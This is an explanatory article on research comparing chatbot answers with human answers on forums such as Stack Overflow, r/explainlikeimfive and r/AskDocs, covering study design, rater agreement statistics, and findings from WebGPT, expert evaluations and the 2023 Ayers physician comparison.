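# Chatbot answers compared with human answers on question-and-answer forums: study designs and findings

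## How a forum comparison is built

A forum comparison is a study that compares a chatbot's answers with those on a question-and-answer forum, a public site where anyone can post a question and volunteers reply. Researchers take questions already posted there and have a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer them. Raters then judge the model's answers against the human ones. Such studies go back to 2021, and many more followed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Most of the questions come from Stack Overflow, where programmers ask about code, and Reddit, a collection of topic forums called subreddits. Their subjects include faulty programs, worrying symptoms and family quarrels.

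### How the forums work

The people who answer questions on these forums are unpaid. On Stack Overflow, readers vote answers up or down, and the votes count toward the writer's reputation, a running total of points. An upvote on an answer is worth 10 points and acceptance by the asker 15, according to Stack Overflow, and users with enough points get many of the tools that moderators have. Reddit users also vote, and by default the comments with the highest scores appear first, as *What Is Reddit?* describes.

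A high score is some evidence of a good answer, though people can vote without knowing the subject and early answers have more time to collect votes. A low score is even weaker evidence of a bad answer, because an answer with no votes may have had no readers. According to *Is reputation on Stack Overflow always a good indicator for users expertise*, most answers on Stack Overflow earn few points or none, and users get most of their reputation from a very small share of highly voted answers.

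Stack Overflow has a second signal, the accepted answer, which only the asker can give, and to only one reply at a time. Meta Stack Exchange, the discussion site for the network to which Stack Overflow belongs, advises askers to pick whatever was most helpful "to you, personally". The help page *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?* explains that acceptance means the answer worked for that person. Some askers never come back to accept anything, and others don't move the mark when a better answer arrives. The site's founders knew from the start that acceptance had limits, and Stack Overflow's *ok now define answered* (2008) explains that the site also has votes partly because some askers can't recognise the best answer.

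*Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) provides a rough measure of how often the accepted answer on Stack Overflow is also the best one. Human judges read 220 questions with their answers, without votes or usernames, and picked the best answer to each. The accepted answer matched their pick 66% of the time. Every question had at least two answers, so picking at random would have matched at most half the time. Acceptance is therefore some evidence of quality, but a study that treats the accepted answer as the best human answer will often be wrong.

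Some medical forums check the credentials of health professionals who reply. Anyone may reply on the subreddit r/AskDocs, which had passed 550,000 subscribers by January 2024 according to *Assessing Large Language Models in Building a Structured Dataset*, but moderators check health professionals' credentials and then add a tag such as "Physician" beside their replies. A similar subreddit, r/medical_advice, requires a photograph of the user's work badge next to a handwritten username. *Exploring the Use of Social Media for Medical Problem Solving* found that doctors wrote only about 2% of the comments there, far fewer than nurses. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, which presents a scoring scheme for AI in health care, used replies from r/AskDocs physicians, but its researchers could not find out the physicians' specialty or experience and did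 not verify their credentials themselves.

Forum threads are convenient for researchers because they are public and already contain human answers, free of charge. The questions are written by people who wanted an answer, in their own words, and they include irrelevant details and omit facts in ways that a researcher's invented questions would not. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, used r/AskDocs partly because US privacy law barred them from putting real patient messages into ChatGPT. Removing the identifying details from those messages might have changed the questions.

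### Choosing the questions and the human baseline

Researchers designing a forum comparison must make five choices, each of which can affect the result: which questions to use, which human reply to compare with the chatbot's, how to prompt the model, who rates the answers, and what the raters measure.

The simplest way to sample questions is to draw them at random from some period or take the newest ones. The OMNI researchers collected the 50 most recent questions on r/AskDocs on a single day in June 2025. Other researchers use a stratified sample, sorting questions into groups and drawing from each group separately. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, sorted programming questions by view count, by whether they were posted before or after ChatGPT's release, and by type (conceptual, how-to or debugging), then drew equally from every combination. This provides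 enough obscure and recent questions to analyze separately, but the overall average no longer represents the forum's ordinary traffic.

Questions are split by date because the model may have seen a thread, including its human answers, if the thread was online when the developer gathered training text. Newer questions reduce that risk, but they may also be harder for the model because they concern newer software.

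Almost all of these comparisons exclude questions that nobody answered, because they need a human answer to compare with the chatbot's. A chatbot's answer, good or bad, might matter most for those questions, since the person asking got no answer from the forum.

Researchers then choose a human baseline, the reply that the chatbot's answer is compared with. Programming studies tend to use the accepted answer. Reddit has no equivalent mark, so studies there usually use the top-voted answer or, in medicine, a reply from a verified physician. Ayers and colleagues took the first reply a physician posted, while the OMNI researchers took the physician reply with the most upvotes. A first reply may be little more than a quick reassurance, so it is probably easier to beat. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), a study of well-being questions, uses two baselines for each post, the top-voted comment and one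 at the 90th percentile of votes, to check whether raters also prefer what the forum prefers.

All of these baselines are samples of what volunteers happened to write. A paid expert given an hour might write something quite different. The OMNI researchers say they did not mean the forum replies they used as a benchmark of physicians' performance.

### Prompting the model

Most researchers paste the forum post into the chatbot unchanged. Kabir and colleagues combined each question's title, body and tags into one prompt and opened a new ChatGPT session for each question, because earlier messages in a session could affect the next answer. Researchers can also add instructions, such as telling the model to keep under 100 words, write like a forum user, or answer as a doctor would. These instructions can change the length and tone of every answer in the study, and raters respond to both.

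The choice of model partly determines whose chatbot use the study represents. Kabir and colleagues used the free version of ChatGPT because students and freelancers were more likely to have it than the paid one. Researchers testing several models can have each one answer every question, which multiplies the rating work, or divide the questions among them. *When LLMs Over-Answer* (2026), a study of questions about the languages engineers use to describe computer hardware, randomly assigned each of its 363 questions to one of four models. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair on average, but no two models answered the same question, so small differences between their results mean little.

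Companies also update models without changing the name, so the query date is part of a study's method. The CHART Collaborative (2025), in *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, reviewed 137 early studies of chatbots giving health advice and found that fewer than 40% reported key details such as the date or the number of chat sessions. Its 12-item checklist includes these details, along with the model version, the exact prompts, who the raters were and whether they knew which answers came from a chatbot. The checklist covers only reporting, so a study can meet every item and still have a weak design.

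### Raters and blinding

Raters may be experts, laypeople or patients. Experts catch mistakes that others miss, but they are expensive and are sometimes the researchers themselves. Laypeople are more like the person who asked and can judge whether an answer is clear or kind, but they usually lack the knowledge to notice that a recommended dose is wrong.

The number of raters per answer also matters. Four medical practitioners scored every answer in the OMNI study. In *When LLMs Over-Answer*, a single annotator judged each question, which let the study cover more questions but leaves unknown whether a second annotator would have agreed.

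Blinding means hiding from raters which answer came from a machine. Researchers delete giveaways, such as a sentence in which the chatbot identifies itself as an AI, and label the answers neutrally, for example "Answer A" and "Answer B". They also randomize the order because raters may favor whichever answer they read first. With random order, this bias helps the chatbot about as often as the human.

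Chatbot prose has a recognisable look, so a rater who has used ChatGPT may well guess the source of an answer even when it is hidden. A sensible precaution is to ask raters which replies they think an AI wrote, as *When AI Gives Advice* did. Other researchers attach a true or false source label to answers to measure how far the label alone shifts the ratings.

### What the raters record

In a pairwise preference task, the rater sees two answers to the same question and chooses the better one, or sometimes a tie. The task is quick and detects small differences. It doesn't show whether the winning answer was excellent or just the better of two poor ones, and a narrow win counts as much as a wide one.

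Raters using a rating scale score one quality at a time. For example, they might score the information in an answer from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good), then give a second score for empathy. Scales can show that both answers were poor. However, two raters with the same opinion of an answer may give it a 3 and a 4, and averaging scores treats the step from "poor" to "acceptable" as equal to the step from "good" to "very good". Raters can also rank the answers when there are more than two.

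Coding is the most laborious method. Kabir and colleagues went through ChatGPT's answers sentence by sentence with a codebook, a list of defined faults, under four headings: correctness, consistency with the human answer, completeness and conciseness. Completeness is how far an answer covers every part of the question and gives the asker what they need to act. It is usually assessed alongside verbosity, which is material the question did not call for. Consistency needs careful interpretation because a programming problem often has several solutions, so an answer can differ from the accepted one and still be right.

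### Agreement between raters

If two raters disagree most of the time, their average says little. The obvious check is to count how often they agree, but some agreement happens by luck. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose two blinded raters each judge two batches of 100 answer pairs. (The numbers are invented.)

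| | Both prefer the chatbot | Both prefer the human | Only rater 1 prefers the chatbot | Only rater 2 prefers the chatbot | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Batch 2 | 78 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

In the first batch, each rater chose the chatbot 50 times out of 100. Two raters choosing at random at that rate would both pick the chatbot in 25% of pairs (0.5 × 0.5) and both pick the human in another 25%, so chance agreement is 0.50. With observed agreement of 0.80, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

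In the second batch each rater chose the chatbot 88 times. Chance agreement is then 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or about 0.79, and the same 80% of matching verdicts gives a kappa of only 0.05. Both raters usually prefer the chatbot, but they hardly agree on which human answers were better, and raw agreement doesn't show this. Kappa on its own can mislead in the other direction, since it drops whenever nearly all the cases are alike. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, note that it can be near zero when raters agree on 85% of cases. It is best to have both figures, particularly in studies where one side wins most of the time.

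Fleiss's kappa, one extension for more than two raters, pools the agreement over all pairs of raters. For 1-to-5 scales, a weighted kappa treats a gap of three points as worse than a gap of one. Many papers label values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". These bands are arbitrary, as *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of agreement among readers of medical scans, acknowledges. Kabir and colleagues considered 0.45 too low to continue and stopped to repair their codebook. Kappa estimates are also imprecise when samples are small. In an example from Vanbelle and colleagues, five obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces with a kappa of 0.45 and a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.67.

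### Liked, correct and helpful

The "better" answer can mean the one raters like more, the one that is correct, or the one that helps the person who asked, so none of these measures alone shows which answer was better in every sense.

A forum user might ask why their program cannot open a file and get two replies. The first is friendly and well organised, but its fix does not work. The second names the true cause in a single line of jargon that the asker cannot follow. Raters may well like the first reply, although only the second is correct and neither gets the file open.

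Preferences and most rating scales measure how much raters like an answer, even when the raters are experts. A doctor draws on medical knowledge when scoring the quality of information, but the score remains an impression unless someone checks the claims against an outside standard. Researchers can test whether code is correct by running it, and they may be able to check medical answers against a clinical guideline. Some questions, such as how to deal with a difficult sister, may have no such standard.

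Helpfulness is the hardest quality to measure, because the asker has usually moved on before the study begins. The closest evidence of the asker's own judgment is the "accepted" mark, which exists only for human answers because the asker never saw the chatbot's. To measure helpfulness directly, researchers would have to give real askers either a human or a chatbot answer and find out what happened next, such as whether the program ran or whether the patient saw a doctor in time.

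## General explanations on Reddit, judged by subject experts

The earliest comparisons used questions from r/explainlikeimfive (ELI5), a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations of things like how jellyfish live without a brain. In 2019 researchers turned its threads into a public dataset of roughly 270,000 questions, also called ELI5. According to *ELI5* (2019), the answers average 130 words, and 94.5% of a random sample of 500 fully addressed the question.

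Early language models gave worse answers than Reddit users did. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, described a system that topped the public leaderboard for ELI5, which scored answers largely by their word overlap with human ones. People who compared the two preferred Reddit's answers 68% of the time and the system's 14%, and called the rest ties. The system's explanation of why most boats are white included an "airbreathing function" useful to pirates. The researchers also found training overlap, where a model has already seen the test material, or something very close to it, during training. At least 81% of the dataset's validation questions, which are supposed to be new to the model, had a paraphrase in the training set.

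### WebGPT against the top-voted answer

Nine months later OpenAI had a model whose answers human raters usually preferred to the Reddit answers. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3, then the company's main language model, a text-only web browser. The model typed commands to search Bing, follow links, scroll and copy passages, then wrote an answer from those passages. It learned this from about 6,000 recordings of people doing the same task. The researchers also collected about 21,500 judgements of which of two answers was better, and used most of them to train a second model to predict such judgements. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest predicted score. This selected answers for their appeal to human raters, which the evaluation also measured.

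For the comparison with Reddit, the researchers removed all citations and references from WebGPT's answers, since Reddit answers rarely have any. They hired new contractors who had not seen the detailed rating instructions from the training phase. In a short page of instructions, the researchers asked these raters which answer was more accurate, which was easier to follow and which would help the asker more. They also told the raters to check unfamiliar claims with a search engine but not to open links in the answers. The researchers did not match the answers for length or style.

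To prevent copying, WebGPT's browser hid all links to Reddit and Quora and blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question or the Reddit answer. These measures covered only what WebGPT read while browsing, and GPT-3 may already have seen some of the threads in its original training.

Raters preferred WebGPT's answer to the top-voted Reddit answer 69% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. By the same measure, Krishna and colleagues' earlier system scored 23% (14% wins plus half of the 18% ties).

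Nakano and colleagues also compared WebGPT's answers with those of paid contractors, who used the same browser and spent about 15 minutes on each question. Raters preferred WebGPT's answers only 56% of the time, 13 points less than in the comparison with Reddit answers. This fits the idea that volunteers' Reddit comments are easier to beat than answers from people paid to research the question. However, the raters in the contractor comparison also saw references and followed longer instructions, so the difference can't be attributed to the human writers alone.

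The researchers trusted the 56% figure more than the comparison with Reddit answers. Without references, they argued, raters struggle to check facts, and with minimal instructions, it is unclear what criteria they applied. WebGPT's style also differed from Reddit's, which weakened the blinding. Many ELI5 questions get only a few low-effort answers. People also go to ELI5 for original, simplified explanations, which the raters had no instruction to look for.

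### Experts in seven fields

WebGPT's raters were mostly well educated, but they were not specialists in the subjects of the questions. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Xu, Song and colleagues recruited 13 subject experts through Upwork, a freelancing site. Each had at least a bachelor's degree in the field and had worked in it. They earned $3.25 per question and reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each, which works out to $6.50 to $13 an hour, so they were probably not senior specialists.

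The researchers used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 without web access, and prompted it for a long answer, with examples and references where necessary. The whole ELI5 dataset might have been in the model's training data, so they took questions posted to r/explainlikeimfive and r/AskHistorians between July and December 2021, after the training data ended.

Experts judged 75 pairs of answers in which one came from the model and the other was a highly upvoted human answer, and 65 pairs in which both were human and one had more upvotes. In each of the 260 judgements, an expert chose the better answer and wrote a paragraph explaining the choice.

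| Field | Experts | Preferred the model to a highly upvoted human answer | Preferred the more upvoted of two human answers | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3 | 53.3% | 76.7% | 0.52 |
| Physics | 2 | 65% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Chemistry | 1 | 50% | 70% | n/a |
| Economics | 2 | 90% | 60% | 0.40 |
| Law | 1 | 90% | 60% | n/a |
| Technology | 1 | 60% | 40% | n/a |
| History | 3 | 24.4% | 80% | 0.65 |
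| Average of fields | | 61.8% | 62.4% | |

The 61.8% average in favor of the model is fragile because it gives every field equal weight. History had 15 model pairs and three experts, while the other fields had 10 pairs each. If every judgement counts equally, the model won 78 of 145, or 54%. The results for single fields are even weaker evidence. The 90% in law, for example, comes from one person who chose the model in nine of ten pairs.

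History was the model's worst field by far. Xu and colleagues think this is because the history questions and their human answers were the longest and most complex. The human answers averaged 356 words, while the model's averaged about 85, even though it was prompted for a long answer. The human baseline was probably also better, because r/AskHistorians has much stricter rules for answers than r/explainlikeimfive. It's therefore hard to tell how much of the result comes from GPT-3's weaker knowledge of history and how much from better human answers.

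Length may have mattered in other fields too. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the experts' choice 68% of the time, and the model wrote its longest answers in law and economics, the two fields where it did best. A longer answer can also cover more of the question, so the experts may not have been responding to length alone.

### The experts' reasons

To find out what the experts cared about, the researchers took 50 of the experts' written explanations of their choices and 50 by WebGPT's raters. They recorded which of nine qualities each explanation mentioned and which had decided the choice.

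The experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of their explanations, and the WebGPT raters in 20 of theirs. Completeness decided the choice in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the raters'. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups, and equally common in each. WebGPT's raters were more likely than the experts to choose an answer because it was concise or gave specific details, qualities a person can judge without knowing the subject.

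One expert rejected a Redditor's answer about blood clots because it wrongly implied that blood thinners break clots down. A rater without medical knowledge could easily have missed this error, particularly as the Redditor was writing from personal experience of a clotting disorder. Another expert preferred the model's explanation of baldness because it gave both hormonal and environmental causes, while the human answer gave only one theory. The same expert noted that about 95% of cases are hereditary, which neither answer mentioned.

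The real difference between the two groups is probably smaller than the difference in counts. The experts' form asked about factual errors and whether each answer covered the whole question, so some of those mentions were prompted. Their explanations were also much longer, averaging 174 words against 46. The two groups had read answers from different models to different questions. WebGPT's raters were told to judge whether an answer's references supported its claims, not whether the claims were true.

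Experts also disagreed with each other, more often when one of the answers came from the model. In one case, two physicists read an answer that compared the sound from a loudspeaker to colliding ocean waves. One rejected it because ocean waves move the water up and down while sound waves push air back and forth. The other chose it because the comparison made the idea easy to grasp. They disagreed about what an explanation for beginners should do, so more expertise would not have settled the matter. Xu and colleagues concluded that a single overall verdict means little and that raters should score qualities such as factuality and completeness separately.

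### Whether votes and acceptance mark the best answer

When experts compared two human answers, they preferred the one with more upvotes 62.4% of the time on average, against 50% by chance. They split evenly in physics and more often chose the answer with fewer votes in technology. In history they chose the answer with more upvotes 80% of the time, but there were only five pairs. Because votes only partly matched the experts' preferences, a model that beats the top-voted answer may not have beaten the best one in the thread. This also applies to studies of everyday advice that use top-voted comments as the baseline.

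Votes are unreliable partly because people tend to choose the answers they see first. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) describes an experiment in which paid online workers chose between answers on an imitation of Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. Even a small change in an answer's position could raise its chance of being chosen by up to 30%, compared with random ordering. On a site that lists high-scoring answers first, an answer that gains votes early can therefore attract more votes because of its position.

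Acceptance has a similar problem. *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016), an analysis of Stack Exchange, found that askers relied on simple cues even more than voters did, and that both relied on them more when a question had many answers. Answers also attracted more votes after being accepted than before, so votes and acceptance are not independent. Stack Overflow used to pin the accepted answer to the top of the page, which probably added to this effect. It now sorts answers by votes instead, according to an announcement on Meta Stack Exchange.

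*Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* remains the most direct test of acceptance. Human judges' choices matched the accepted answers 66% of the time across the 184 questions left after the researchers removed attention checks and the work of careless judges. Each question had exactly two answers, and no question or answer could exceed 1,000 characters. Accepted answers in the larger collection behind the sample averaged 1,160 characters, so the 66% match may not hold for longer answers or threads with more answers.

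The judges were also an imperfect standard. They were online workers with jobs in information technology, and their agreement was only 0.30 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and, like kappa, equals 1 for perfect agreement. Some of the mismatches were probably the judges' mistakes, or cases where both answers were good. But the sample left out answers posted after the accepted one, so it missed any better answers that came later. In the larger collection, the accepted answer was the longest one 63% of the time, close to the 68% for Xu and colleagues' experts.

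*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembled 1.3 million pairs of answers, mostly from Reddit and Stack Exchange. For the forum pairs, the study counted one comment as better than another only if it was posted later and still scored higher, which partly corrects for early answers having more time to collect votes. In a sample of about 5,000 pairs, coherence and completeness were the best predictors of which answer people preferred, ahead of factuality.

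Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, found a different pattern in 1.17 million answers from Reddit, Quora and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Among answers to the same question, those with more votes tended to be more emotional and more memorably written. Explicit reasoning was weakly associated with fewer votes. The difference may come from the questions, since Jahan and colleagues kept only requests for factual explanation and removed requests for advice or opinion. In either case, readers can give the most votes to the answer they enjoyed most, even if another is more accurate.

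### Newer models, similar raters

WebGPT and text-davinci-002 are now several generations old, so their win rates don't show what current chatbots can do. The weakness in history has also narrowed. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) compared leading models with about 20 history professors and doctoral students on material based on China's imperial examinations. The models were competitive on historical reasoning and essay writing, but did far worse on factual questions and the meaning of terms than historians who could consult references. This test was more demanding than the one GPT-3 failed, and those historians set a higher standard than Reddit comments.

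Yet preference rates have not risen as much as the models' abilities. Zhang and colleagues had 100 people compare recent models' answers with real forum answers of matching popularity, and the raters preferred the models' answers in 60.4% of 134 pairs. This is close to the 61.8% for GPT-3 in 2023, although the questions, raters and human baselines differed. The raters in Zhang's study chose the answer they would "like or endorse", and a model can become much more accurate without people choosing its answers much more often on that basis.

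It is still hard to hide from raters whether a person or a model wrote an answer. In the same test, raters judged the forum answer more human-looking in 93.3% of pairs, but they still usually preferred the model's. They chose the more human-looking answer and the one they preferred on the same screen, so thinking about who wrote an answer may have affected their preference.

Raters' difficulty with facts is likely to matter more as models improve. Nakano and colleagues found in 2021 that their raters had trouble spotting subtle false statements, and better models make fewer obvious ones. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, a 2026 study of how people judge long AI-written reports, used a stricter design than matching experts to a field. Its five experts wrote their own questions and then judged the answers, so each rater knew exactly what the asker had wanted.

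## Doctors' replies on r/AskDocs against ChatGPT in 2023

People on r/AskDocs often have to decide what to do next, such as whether to see a doctor about a knock on the head, so a wrong answer can cause harm. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, Ayers and colleagues published a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* comparing its answers to these questions with replies from verified physicians. Clinicians preferred the chatbot's answer in almost four out of five judgements.

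The researchers were mainly interested in the electronic messages patients send their doctors, and hoped a chatbot could draft replies for doctors to check and edit. These messages had increased 1.6-fold with the pandemic, and each one added about 2.3 minutes of work. The study used Reddit questions as a substitute for real patient messages.

### The exchanges and the raters

The researchers randomly drew 195 exchanges from October 2022, each a question and a physician's reply. They had aimed for 200, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a split as narrow as 55 to 45. They left out replies by nurses and laypeople because they expected physicians' replies to be better. Thirteen exchanges had two physician replies. The researchers used only the first, but including the second hardly changed the results.

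On December 22 and 23, 2022, the researchers pasted the title and text of each question into a new ChatGPT session and saved the answer. The model was GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. The physicians had written their replies before ChatGPT was released, so they can't have used it. The threads were only about two months old when ChatGPT answered them, so they are unlikely to have been in its training data.

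Four doctors and a nurse practitioner, from fields including pediatrics, oncology and infectious disease, rated the answers. Three of the five judged each exchange, for 585 judgements in all. They read the question and both answers, which were shown in random order and without phrases that identified the chatbot. They then had to choose the better answer, with no option for a tie, and score each one from 1 to 5, separately for "the quality of information provided" and "the empathy or bedside manner provided".

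### The results

Raters preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of the 585 judgements. It also led on both scales.

| | ChatGPT | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Mean quality score | 4.13 | 3.26 |
| Answers rated good or very good | 78.5% | 22.1% |
| Answers rated below acceptable | 2.6% | 27.2% |
| Mean empathy score | 3.65 | 2.15 |
| Answers rated empathetic or very empathetic | 45.1% | 4.6% |
| Mean length | 211 words | 52 words |

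On average, the raters scored the quality of the physicians' replies a little above "acceptable". But a quarter of the replies had 17 words or fewer, though the questions averaged 180 words.

Ayers and colleagues also expressed the gaps as ratios, which make the empathy result sound more extreme than it was. They calculated that empathetic answers were 9.8 times as common from the chatbot. That ratio is so high partly because very few physician replies reached the threshold, about 9 of 195 against 88 for the chatbot. They also described the physicians' replies as 41% less empathetic, but this percentage depends on where the scale starts. Numbering the same five options from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5 would make it 57%. A safer summary is that the typical physician reply was "slightly empathetic" and the typical chatbot answer fell between "moderately empathetic" and "empathetic".

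Replies that scored well for quality also tended to score well for empathy, more so for physicians (correlation 0.59) than for the chatbot (0.32). A one-line reply can easily lose points on both scales, which may explain the difference. Raters may also have given kind replies higher scores for their information. The correlations are consistent with both explanations.

### Where the measures disagree

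The researchers published six of the exchanges and summarized the questions to protect the people who asked them. Each score is the average of three raters' scores.

| Question about | Raters who preferred ChatGPT | Quality: ChatGPT / physician | Empathy: ChatGPT / physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| A swallowed toothpick | 3 of 3 | 4.67 / 3.33 | 4.33 / 2.00 |
| A head injury | 3 of 3 | 4.33 / 4.67 | 4.67 / 2.33 |
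| Bleach in the eye | 3 of 3 | 4.00 / 3.33 | 4.67 / 2.33 |
| A lump on the penis | 3 of 3 | 5.00 / 3.33 | 3.33 / 1.67 |
| Bleeding and a painful swelling | 2 of 3 | 4.00 / 3.00 | 2.00 / 1.33 |
| A lingering cough | 1 of 3 | 4.00 / 3.67 | 3.00 / 2.67 |

Answering a question about a head injury, the physician listed eight warning signs, such as vomiting and confusion, and told the asker to rush to the emergency room if any developed within 24 hours. The chatbot gave a similar list, recommended seeing a medical professional in any case, and added advice about rest and contact sports. The physician's answer scored higher for quality, but all three raters preferred the chatbot's, possibly because it scored much higher for empathy.

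For a question about a cough, two of the three raters preferred the physician's answer even though the chatbot's scored higher on both scales, so empathy can't explain their preference. The physician suggested a particular decongestant and warned of its side effect, said that the cough would probably just take time to clear, and raised the possibility of mild asthma, which an inhaler might help. The chatbot named several possible illnesses and recommended seeing a health care provider. Its first tip was to drink plenty of fluids, although the asker had already said that water wasn't helping.

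In both cases the gap in quality is one point from one rater, so these examples are weak evidence of what the raters valued. They do show that the overall preference was not simply the sum of the two scores. A rater could rate one answer slightly higher for information and higher for manner and still choose the other, perhaps because it was more specific or easier to act on.

The replies to the question about bleeding and swelling show that a more complete answer does not always reflect more expertise. The physician wrote only that it could be an infected pilonidal cyst, a pocket in the skin near the tailbone, and that the asker should see a primary care provider or go to urgent care. The chatbot explained several other possible causes, including hemorrhoids and anal fissures, but never mentioned that kind of cyst. It also described what an examination would involve and how to reduce the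 swelling in the meantime. Two of the three raters preferred the chatbot's answer. Nobody examined the patient, so the physician's guess can't be confirmed, but such a guess takes clinical experience, and raters who reward coverage would give it little credit.

### The length check

ChatGPT's answers were four times as long as the physicians' replies, which gave them room to cover more of the question and may also have made them look more caring. To find out how much length mattered, Ayers and colleagues repeated the comparison with only the longer physician replies. Preference for the chatbot fell from 78.6% to 71.4% against replies above the median length, and to 62.0% against the longest quarter. Longer physician replies also scored higher for quality and empathy, but still lower than the chatbot's answers.

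The chatbot's lead therefore did not come only from beating one-line replies. If it had, the lead would have disappeared once those were gone.

The check can't show which answers would be preferred at equal length, because even the longest quarter of physician replies, which started at about 62 words, were mostly much shorter than the chatbot's answers, which averaged 211. Physician replies averaged 52 words overall and three quarters of them had at least 17, so the longest quarter can't have averaged more than about 174 words and probably averaged well below that. Preference for the chatbot was still falling at the longest physician replies in the data, so the two might be equally preferred at equal length.

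Physicians also chose how much to write, and those who wrote more may have been more conscientious or known more about the patient's problem. Some of the fall from 78.6% to 62.0% could therefore come from better replies rather than extra length. Setting a length limit in advance, as later researchers did with questions about cancer, avoids this.

### How much 585 ratings are worth

Three clinicians who read the same pair of answers will often agree because the answers are the same, so the second and third ratings of a question add less information than ratings of new questions would. Ignoring this overlap generally makes confidence intervals too narrow. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* (Littenberg and MacLean, 2006) explains this problem for patients who share a doctor's practice. Ayers and colleagues gave a 95% confidence interval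 of 75.0% to 81.8% for the chatbot's win rate, which is about as wide as it would be if all 585 ratings were independent.

The usual correction divides the number of ratings by a quantity called the design effect. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives the formula:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of ratings per question, and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how similar the ratings of one question are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than ratings of different questions, and 1 if they are always identical. The published results don't include the ICC, so any value is an assumption. *The story vs the storyteller*, a study in which 24 people rated each of 48 video clips of patients' stories, assumed values between 0.5 and 0.7.

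With three ratings per question and an ICC of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. The 585 ratings then carry as much information as about 293 independent ones, and the margin of error grows:

- With 585 independent ratings: 1.96 × √(0.786 × 0.214 / 585) = 0.033, or 3.3 percentage points
- With 293: 1.96 × √(0.786 × 0.214 / 293) = 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points

The interval becomes roughly 74% to 83%, still far above 50%. Even if all three raters always agreed, leaving only 195 independent judgements, the margin of error would be 5.8 points and the raters' preference for the chatbot would still be clear.

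The correction matters more for the longest quarter of physician replies, which covers only about 49 questions. With the same ICC of 0.5, the interval widens from the published 54.0% to 69.3% to about 51% to 73%, and with an ICC of 0.7 its lower end almost reaches 50%. The chatbot's lead over these replies is therefore much less certain than its lead overall.

All the judgements came from only five clinicians, who made an average of 117 each, and five others might have preferred different answers. The researchers averaged the raters' scores and did not report kappa or any other measure of their agreement.

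### Blinding and the raters' stake in the study

The raters were not told which answers came from ChatGPT, but many of them could probably tell. James Davenport, a professor of information technology at the University of Bath, said that length and style "surely made it obvious in practice". His comments appeared in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses*, which collected responses from British academics. Harvard Health's *Can AI answer medical questions better than your doctor?* (2024) makes the same criticism about at least some of the answers. Ayers and colleagues did not report asking the raters to guess which answers came from the chatbot.

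Weak blinding matters more here because all five raters were coauthors of the paper, which the researchers acknowledged could have biased the ratings. According to the paper's disclosures, two raters had helped design the study, and one of them had also worked on the statistical analysis. A third advised a company that makes health care chatbots. A rater who recognizes the chatbot's style and expects the technology to be useful may rate its answers a little more generously without noticing, though there is no evidence that any of the five favored ChatGPT on purpose.

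Some of the academics also objected to the questions the raters had to answer. Maria Liakata, who studies language technology at Queen Mary University of London, thought that asking which response was "better" was too vague and that raters should have judged qualities such as fluency and informativeness separately. She added that nobody knew how well the physicians wrote English, which could have affected their scores for quality and empathy. Mirella Lapata of the University of Edinburgh pointed out that, without a control for length, the raters might have been judging style more than content.

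### Accuracy

The raters did not score accuracy separately. In the version first published online, Ayers and colleagues wrote that the raters had not assessed the chatbot's answers for accuracy or fabricated information. In the final version, they added that accuracy was part of each quality score and overall preference, although the raters had not assessed it "independently and specifically" for either the doctors' or the chatbot's answers.

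In both versions, the researchers describe no step in which the raters looked anything up, so a rater could have missed a fluently worded mistake on a subject outside their specialty, whether the chatbot or a physician made it.

The toothpick question shows how this could affect the result. The physician said that after a few hours the toothpick had probably reached the intestines, and told the asker to go to an emergency room if a stomach ache developed. The chatbot said that without symptoms it was "safe to assume" that the toothpick had passed through the digestive system. Davenport considered the physician's answer more accurate, since a person can feel fine while the toothpick is still inside. Yet all three raters preferred the chatbot's answer, rating its quality 4.67 against 3.33 for the physician's.

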